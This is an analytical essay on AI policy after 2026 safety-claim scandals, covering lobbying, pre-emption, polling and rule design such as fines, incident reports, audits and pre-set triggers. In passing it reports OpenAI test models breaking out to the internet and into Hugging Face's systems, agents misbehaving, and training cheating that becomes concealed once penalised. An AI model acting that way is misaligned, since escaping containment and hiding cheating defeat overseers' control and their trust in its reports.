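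Companies can afford to oppose rules for years. Issue One, a non-profit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, calculates that eight large technology companies spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025. In the first half of 2026, 11 companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million, 10% more than a year earlier (Issue One, 2026). Meta spent the most of the large technology companies in the first quarter, at $7.1 million (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). At its 2025 rate of revenue, Meta earns that amount in less than 20 minutes. It spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

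AI developers are newer to lobbying in Washington. Four years ago OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia had no federal lobbyists. In the third quarter of 2026 they spent a combined $7.5 million or so, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. These totals show how much the companies care about legislation, but because some of them lobby for more oversight, the totals don't measure how much they oppose it.

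Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 midterm elections. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on a campaign if it does not coordinate with the candidate. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts AI super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 congressional seats. The larger network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), one of the campaign's aims is to punish legislators who push state AI rules. The other network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

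The biggest contest between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is poor evidence that voters reject AI rules. It is also poor evidence that money decides such races, because the side that spent more lost.

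The Bores race shows that some money supports AI regulation, so the head of one advocacy group was exaggerating when they told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But legislators considering an AI bill now know that it could attract an $8 million campaign against them. Some may quietly decide not to introduce one, and election results can't be used to count how often that happens.

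The November results weakened the threat. Leading the Future's allied groups spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans either network supported in the closest races also lost, so voters may have been reacting to the party more than to AI. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

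By late October, only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Much of the money went to safe seats, where it could hardly affect the result but may have earned the goodwill of future members of Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes a change of tactics to a backlash from both parties.

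### Federal pressure on state laws

States had passed most American AI rules, so companies that wanted fewer rules sought federal pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to achieve some of the moratorium's aims without Congress. A president can tell federal agencies to challenge state laws but cannot repeal those laws by decree.

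Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems used for decisions such as hiring, is one example. The executive order criticised the act by name. On 9 April 2026, xAI sued to overturn the act, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Three days after that, a federal court ordered the state's attorney general not to enforce the act while the case and the state's rulemaking continued (PPC Land, 2026). In May, the legislature replaced the act with rules on disclosure and consumer rights that start in January 2027. Colorado had already postponed the act once under pressure from business, so the federal campaign was probably not the only reason for its replacement.

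The FTC still objected, writing in July that the new Colorado law "poses many of the same concerns". No court has yet tested its argument that federal deception law overrides such state rules. The episode involved no exposed safety claim, which shows that rules can loosen for reasons unrelated to the event that produced them.

Congress has kept drafting AI legislation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Senate draft that Stan reported in September offered stronger federal powers in return for overriding state laws. This trade explains much of the deadlock, because supporters of federal safeguards fear losing the state ones, and many supporters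 of pre-emption don't want strict federal safeguards. The dispute also helped block Senator Warner's bill.

Opponents of binding rules also point to China. Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). This is a serious argument against a long pause that only American companies would observe. It is much weaker against a duty to describe safety tests truthfully, which takes a developer little time. The Chinese government also acted quickly to restrict safety claims about "smart driving", which suggests that it does not see such restrictions as optional.

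### Developers that supported rules

Anthropic supported SB 53, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. On a sympathetic reading, Anthropic worries about severe risks and wants a law that stops competitors from gaining an advantage by taking fewer precautions. But David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused the company in October 2025 of stirring up fear to get rules that would hurt smaller companies.

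SB 53 is weak evidence for Sacks's reading, because most of its requirements don't apply to smaller developers. A simpler commercial motive fits better. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the law required little change from it and made its largest competitors keep publishing theirs. A reputation for caution may also help Anthropic sell to businesses. These motives are compatible with sincere concern.

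Support for a rule that would burden the company would be more informative. In 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to remove parts of SB 1047 that would have let the state act before any harm occurred. After they amended the bill, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. This suggests that Anthropic wants some regulation but also negotiates over how demanding it is.

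In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, while its president, Greg Brockman, was funding a campaign to override state laws. The money was his own, but a legislator would still have reason to ask which position the company would defend when a bill came to a vote.

### Why state attorneys general act when Congress does not

An attorney general can sue under existing deception law without anyone else's vote and without first settling the dispute over pre-emption. A federal bill usually needs a committee's approval, time on the House floor, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so opponents can block it at any one of these stages.

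State attorneys general also have political incentives to act. Voters elect them in 43 states, and many later run for governor or the Senate. A suit on behalf of children attracts attention, may bring the state money, and lets a Republican confront a technology company without supporting a new regulator. States can also share the cost of an investigation, as 42 of them are doing in investigating OpenAI.

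State attorneys general from both parties have an interest in protecting their own powers. In May 2025, 40 of them urged Congress to reject the moratorium on state AI laws. The December executive order said that the administration's proposal for a federal law should not pre-empt state laws on child safety, the issue the attorneys general favour most.

Electoral motives probably affect when states sue. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, 20 days before the midterms. But their joint investigation had begun by June, and elections alone cannot explain why officials from both parties chose the same target. The same incentives also explain which cases attorneys general don't pursue. No state sued Google over the missing safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a case with no bereaved parents who could appear with an attorney general at a press conference.

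### Whether opinion moved after the 2026 incidents

Experiments on corporate scandals suggest that news coverage makes people care more about regulation and somewhat more likely to support it. Most Americans already wanted more AI regulation before July 2026. In a March poll, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done too little, in a survey that ended the same month.

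The table compares answers before and after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. The first row comes from Quinnipiac and the others from *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September) |
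| Wants more regulation of AI | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October) |
| AI is among the top five priorities for the president and Congress | 7% (December 2025) | 11% (August), 16% (September), 21% (October) |

People's general view of AI did not get worse. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the result as "little changed", and the two-point difference is too small to be meaningful. Support for regulation rose by six points, which is probably more than chance. If each Navigator poll had 1,000 respondents, sampling error alone would rarely produce a gap larger than about four points. But the earlier poll was taken seven months before the disclosure, so part of the rise may have happened before the disclosure too.

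The clearest change in the polls is that the share of people who ranked AI among their top five priorities nearly doubled between August and October, when companies were disclosing one incident after another. In those months, candidates were also arguing about data centres, and leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown. The polls cannot isolate the effect of the incidents, let alone show whether people objected to the break-ins or to what OpenAI had said about its tests.

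Politicians still risked little by waiting. Even in October, 61% of people chose inflation and the cost of living, and only a third as many chose AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well and that the two parties were almost level among those who preferred one, so neither stood to lose many voters to the other by doing nothing. This may be why Congress did not act even though most voters told Reuters/Ipsos that it was not taking the risks seriously enough (*Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously*, Political Wire, 2026).

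### Whether exposure changes more than form and timing

Many of these rules originated before the scandal. SB 1047 and China's notice on driver assistance both predated the exposures, and New York passed a law much like California's without a scandal of its own. The link between scandals and new rules is also weak in historical data on corporate scandals. One interpretation is that governments would have regulated anyway, and exposure affected when they acted and which clauses they added.

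How far this view is right depends on the period considered. Suppose, for illustration, that a bill has a 10% chance of passing in any year, and an exposure raises the chance to 50% for one year only. The exposure adds 40 percentage points to the bill's chance of passing within that year. Over ten years, it adds only 16 points, raising the chance from 65% to 81%. The difference keeps shrinking over longer periods, so the effect looks more like a change in when the bill passes than in whether it passes.

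An exposure can determine whether a rule exists even if the bill was written earlier, because most bills fail and the exposure may be what gets one passed. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, so a relevant bill will already exist for almost any exposure. Some rules also had no earlier draft. Congress was loosening aircraft certification until the MAX crashes, and California's chatbot bill appeared three months after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI.

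The older drafts explain SB 53 and China's advertising limits well, but not the aviation act and probably not the chatbot law. Timing also matters more for AI models, which developers replace within months, than for aircraft, which stay in service for decades.

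## How rules can make safety claims checkable

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's models ten days later, so that exposure cannot have prompted the law. Most exposures have depended on luck, such as a leaked document, an alert victim or traces on a public wiki. Penalties for false statements do little unless somebody can find those statements. Lawmakers can rely less on luck if they combine penalties with incident reports, protection for employees who speak out, audits, and measures agreed in advance.

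### Penalties for false statements

The best argument for fining companies that make false safety statements is that the state does not have to decide how safe a model must be. It only has to show that a statement did not match the facts. Whether the threat of a fine deters a company depends on a simple condition:

*p* × *C* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance of getting caught, *C* is the total cost of getting caught and *G* is the gain from misleading people. The condition assumes that the company cares only about money and estimates all three correctly.

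California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, which is $1 million about every 13 minutes. Suppose that a misleading statement lets a company of this size release a model a week early, and that the early release adds 1% to that week's revenue. The gain is then about $7.6 million, so a single fine would not deter the company even if detection were certain. If the chance of getting caught is 20%, *C* has to exceed $38 million, the equivalent of 38 maximum fines. (The example somewhat overstates the gain, because it uses revenue instead of profit.)

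The fine is only part of *C*. Cruise paid authorities about $2.1 million, but the suspension of its permits hurt it far more. Meta, by contrast, agreed to pay the states at least $12.19 billion. A company caught misleading people may also lose business customers, pay more for insurance and face investor lawsuits. But no American state requires a permit to release an AI model, so AI developers do not risk a permit suspension like Cruise's.

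Legislators could raise the fine. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, or about $1.2 billion for OpenAI at its third-quarter revenue rate. Legislators could also raise the chance of detection, *p*, since doubling *p* has the same effect as doubling *C*. The other four design choices work largely by raising *p*.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers smaller frontier developers, but its penalty clause doesn't apply to them, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

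### Whether liability makes companies say less

The main objection to these penalties is that a company can avoid them by saying little, as it can under deception law. Executives may stop talking frankly about catastrophic risk, and the public could lose useful statements along with false ones.

The best response is to combine the ban with a duty to publish, as SB 53 does by requiring large developers to publish their frameworks. A company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe and justify each redaction where it safely can. It must also keep the full text for five years, which lets an investigator compare it with the published version.

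This reply is weaker for smaller developers, whose required reports contain only basic facts such as a model's release date and intended uses. It also does not apply to interviews, blog posts and research papers, which remain voluntary. While SB 53's ban was in force, OpenAI published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, so liability does not stop every company from disclosing problems, although OpenAI was under unusual pressure to explain itself.

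Disclosure rules work best when they require specific facts. SB 53 requires developers to disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Google's 2025 answer about the UK's AI Security Institute could have met that requirement, even though it left out the timing. A rule requiring the dates of outside tests would have covered the timing too, with almost no extra work.

### Mandatory incident reports

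A company usually learns of its own failures first, and even a victim may rely on the company to find out, as Australia's government did after the Medicare breach. A rule that requires companies to report failures by a deadline gives officials facts to compare with the companies' claims.

Much depends on what counts as an incident. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tried them on ten real and constructed cases. They also identified weaknesses in existing laws:

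- **Waiting for harm.** Under SB 53, a company need not report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, unless the theft leads to death or injury. The thief may cause that harm months later, where the developer cannot see it. By contrast, international health rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.
- **Counting incidents one at a time.** At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image might seem minor by itself. EU rules for banks and other financial firms require them to combine computer failures that share a cause.
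- **Looking only for events.** OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. That harm has no start date. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which track fraud losses against a normal level and act when losses exceed a set limit.

Even a broader definition can still leave out relevant cases. The researchers' own criteria excluded three of the ten, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. A very broad duty to report would also send officials too many trivial reports, so legislators might do better to require immediate notice of a few serious events and periodic totals for the rest.

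### Near misses and the fear of punishment

The more serious objection to mandatory reports is that punishing companies for what they disclose rewards those that hide incidents. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $5 million in fines and bad publicity, and a hidden incident has a 10% chance of being discovered. A company that considers only money will report the incident only if its discovery would cost more than $50 million. If the law waived the fine and kept the report confidential, reporting might cost $500,000, and that threshold would fall to $5 million.

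Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, found a similar effect in a model of AI training. In the model, penalising detected cheating favours concealed cheating if a monitor misses it often enough to make up for the disadvantage of hiding it.

In 1997 a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. The next year it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to the Civil Aviation Administration of Denmark (2007). Parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) says the new system makes reporting compulsory but protects those who report, including pilots and air traffic controllers, against punishment and disclosure.

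In US aviation, one agency collects voluntary safety reports and another punishes violations. The FAA asked NASA to run the reporting system, which began in 1976, because it recognised that pilots would not trust their own regulator with their mistakes, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* rule, the FAA may not use these reports for enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. The system receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *CALLBACK* bulletin.

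These figures show that people report more when they feel safe, but they don't measure how many accidents the reports prevented. The evidence for the Danish fall is also only a before-and-after comparison, though the timing makes fear of publicity the most likely cause.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that AI has no widely used system for reporting near misses. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38% of incidents. A system for AI would therefore depend on staff being willing to report.

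Lawmakers should copy aviation's immunity only in part, because it protects individuals such as pilots, who rarely profit from a mistake, whereas an AI company may profit from the unsafe test it has to report. A sensible compromise would waive penalties for a near miss that a company reports promptly and completely, but keep them for late or false reports and for any harm done. If a report proves that an earlier safety claim was wrong, a company that corrects the claim at the same time should face a lighter penalty than one that keeps repeating it.

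California keeps incident reports out of public records and will publish only anonymous annual totals, starting in January 2027. The reports go to the state's emergency office, which may pass them to the attorney general. Illinois requires companies to report to its attorney general as well, who can sue them. Neither state's act promises immunity. Outsiders cannot use confidential reports to check a company's public claims.

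### Protection for employees who speak out

Employees can reveal what a company knew when it made a claim, which tests and incident reports often cannot show. Frances Haugen's documents showed what Meta knew. Protecting employees who come forward also costs the state very little, since they already have the information.

SB 53 makes retaliation against the safety staff it covers hard to defend in court. If an employee shows that retaliation probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A judge can order temporary relief before the case ends, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Large developers must also give anyone who uses their anonymous internal reporting channel a monthly update on the investigation.

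SB 53 does not protect leaks to newspapers, and it exempts employees' reports from public records requests. Officials can therefore check an accusation before anyone else hears it, so a mistaken report does little damage. These limits address companies' fair objection that employees may be wrong, hold a grudge or reveal details that help an attacker.

The act's remedies are a greater weakness. Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) notes that employees can obtain only court orders and legal fees under the act's whistleblower provisions. A reinstatement order is of limited use to someone who no longer wants to work at the company, and it does not replace lost shares, which OpenAI's exit agreements put at risk. Other laws may allow compensation, and California's general whistleblower law protects any employee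 who reports a breach of SB 53, but someone who reports a danger that breaks no law has fewer other legal options. Adding compensation for lost pay and equity to the act would protect these employees better.

### Independent audits with real access

An auditor can check claims that other outsiders can't, without making the company's secrets public. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors examine the internals of models and training processes, read governance records, interview staff and review how a company allocates its computing power. An auditor with that access could have determined whether OpenAI gave its safety team the fifth of its computing power that it had promised.

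They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more private information and examine the whole company. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the two upper levels are not yet feasible. So even a good audit today cannot guarantee that a developer is honest. Some of the authors work for groups that assess AI systems, and would probably gain from more auditing, but they state this limit openly.

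The Illinois law is less ambitious. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that from January 2028 large developers must hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days. Failing to do so can cost $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), developers must let the auditor see all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted documents, but may insist that the auditor read it on site. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

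The auditor mainly checks whether a company follows its own framework, and the company can weaken that framework if it publishes the change and gives a reason. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, which is the main objection to private audits.

A field experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how serious this problem can be. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Plants could pay as little as $200 to $300 for an audit, often less than it cost to take the measurements. Under this system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, with many of the false readings just below it.

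The researchers randomly chose half the plants for a different system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the cost of real measurements.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The plants then cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it the most. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot show which mattered most.

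Gujarat's original rules proved weak even though they required qualified auditors, limited how long one firm could audit a plant and put dishonest auditors at risk of losing their licence. Illinois's ban on fees tied to results may prove weak too if a company can hire a more agreeable auditor the next year. The White House accord has the same weakness, since its signatories hire their own auditors. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running the act, so it could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself.

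Repeating an audit is harder for AI than for pollution, because engineers agree on how to measure smoke but not on how to measure a model's autonomy. A second auditor could still check factual claims, such as whether and when a company ran a test and whether monitors covered it. There may also be too few qualified auditors. According to the California Assembly, this was why the audits in SB 53, which were later removed from the bill, were not due to start until 2030. A shortage is a good reason to start with factual claims, which take less specialised skill to check, but it doesn't justify dropping audits altogether, as California did.

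### Measures agreed in advance

After a misleading safety claim is exposed, officials have to decide what to do while the company argues that the problem is small and already fixed. A law can settle part of that decision in advance by specifying an event and the required response. For example, it could require a company to stop a test if the model reaches the internet without permission, and to resume only after an outside reviewer agrees. The response then does not depend on whether the public is angry or a release date is near.

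*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a structured argument, before releasing a frontier model, that it does not threaten national security. For example, a developer might claim that the model cannot help a technically skilled person without security training find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakens a claim would count as an incident, even if no one was harmed, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then coordinate an emergency response, examine the model and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

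Ortega's proposal covers only publicly released models, so legislators would have to extend it to tests of unreleased ones. Under the extended rule, if OpenAI had filed a claim in early 2026 that models under test could not reach the internet, it would have had to report the first breach in late May, about six weeks before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

The same approach could keep audits up to date. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when an important assumption no longer holds, and they want serious incidents to prompt a new review. Otherwise a company could advertise a clean audit of a system it has since changed.

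Critics can object that nobody can choose the right triggers in advance. A sensitive trigger will stop harmless work, and a developer that writes its own claims can make them too vague to be shown false. False alarms are manageable if the automatic step is small and reversible. Suppose that one alarm in 20 is real and each pause costs $2 million. The rule pays for itself if stopping a real incident early prevents more than $40 million of harm on average. A permanent ban would need much stronger evidence. To prevent vague claims, an agency would have to approve their wording before release, which requires technical staff that few governments have.

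### Rules that fall on the wrong company

Weak rules can also make a product less safe if they apply to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* with a model of two firms. A developer builds a general-purpose AI system and chooses how safe to make it. A specialist then adapts it, for instance into a medical chatbot, and can make it safer. The two firms share the revenue.

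The simplest version of the model rests on strong assumptions. Safety is a single number, and safer products earn more. Each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. Both firms have all the relevant information and maximise their own profit, and the regulator enforces a minimum standard perfectly.

If the firms split revenue equally and every cost and revenue coefficient is 1, each firm's profit is:

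½ × (final safety) − (safety the firm added)²

The table gives the results for three sets of rules.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

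A weak standard that applies only to the specialist reduces safety from 0.50 to 0.40. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.40, so it stops spending on safety and earns more. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard has this effect whenever the two firms share revenue and costs take this form. A standard at or above the unregulated level of safety cannot reduce safety this way.

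Setting standards for both firms doubles the level of safety and raises both firms' profits. Each firm would gain if both spent more on safety, but neither can trust the other to do so without a rule. This may help explain why some developers ask for regulation.

The theoretical model leaves out deception because it assumes everyone can see how safe the product is. In practice, a specialist may have to take the developer's word, which strengthens the case for making developers prove their claims. SB 53 and the Illinois act apply to the developers of the largest AI models. California's companion chatbot law applies to whoever offers the chatbot, which may be a small firm using another company's AI model. That firm then has the duty to prevent harmful conversations, though it may know little about how the AI model was trained. The theoretical model does not show that this law has backfired,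 but it suggests that the supplier should have duties too.

### Keeping hasty rules up to date

Legislators who act soon after an exposure will probably get some details wrong. They can make the law expire on a set date, require a review, or let an agency update the rules. The choice matters most a few years later, when the public has lost interest.

| Choice | If legislators do nothing | Main danger |
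|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The law ends | Companies only have to block its renewal |
| Review date | The law stays as it is | It becomes outdated |
| Standing authority | An agency can still change the rules | Companies lobby the agency, or new leaders weaken the rules |

An expiry date forces legislators to look at the evidence and removes bad laws that nobody would bother to repeal, but it also removes good ones. If each renewal vote has an 80% chance of success, a law has a 41% chance of being renewed four times. The Boeing case supports John Coffee's warning that companies would wait for the expiry date, since the part of the 2020 aviation act that Congress relaxed was the part with a deadline.

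A review is safer but may achieve little. From January 2027, California's technology department must advise the legislature each year on whether SB 53 still covers the right models and companies, but it cannot change the act's computing-power threshold itself. The review matters because developers may learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power than the threshold.

For this reason, *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, argues that a federal law should let agencies set standards and hold companies to them. An agency can keep working after press coverage ends. It can also loosen rules without a vote in Congress, as federal regulators did with crash reporting for automated cars. The FTC's reversal of its order against Rytr shows how much can depend on who runs an agency.

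A reasonable compromise is to make the basic duties permanent and let an agency adjust only the technical details. Computing thresholds and test methods will become outdated as models improve, but the duties to tell the truth, report serious incidents and admit auditors will not. The law could let the agency tighten the technical details after public consultation, but require the legislature's approval to loosen them. Companies would object that hasty mistakes would then be hard to undo, so the agency should be able to suspend a faulty requirement for a few months while legislators decide.

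Under the May amendment, Illinois's emergency agency must recommend any changes to the law each year, starting in January 2029. The first year of audits will have ended by then, so legislators should have some evidence of whether the audits work.
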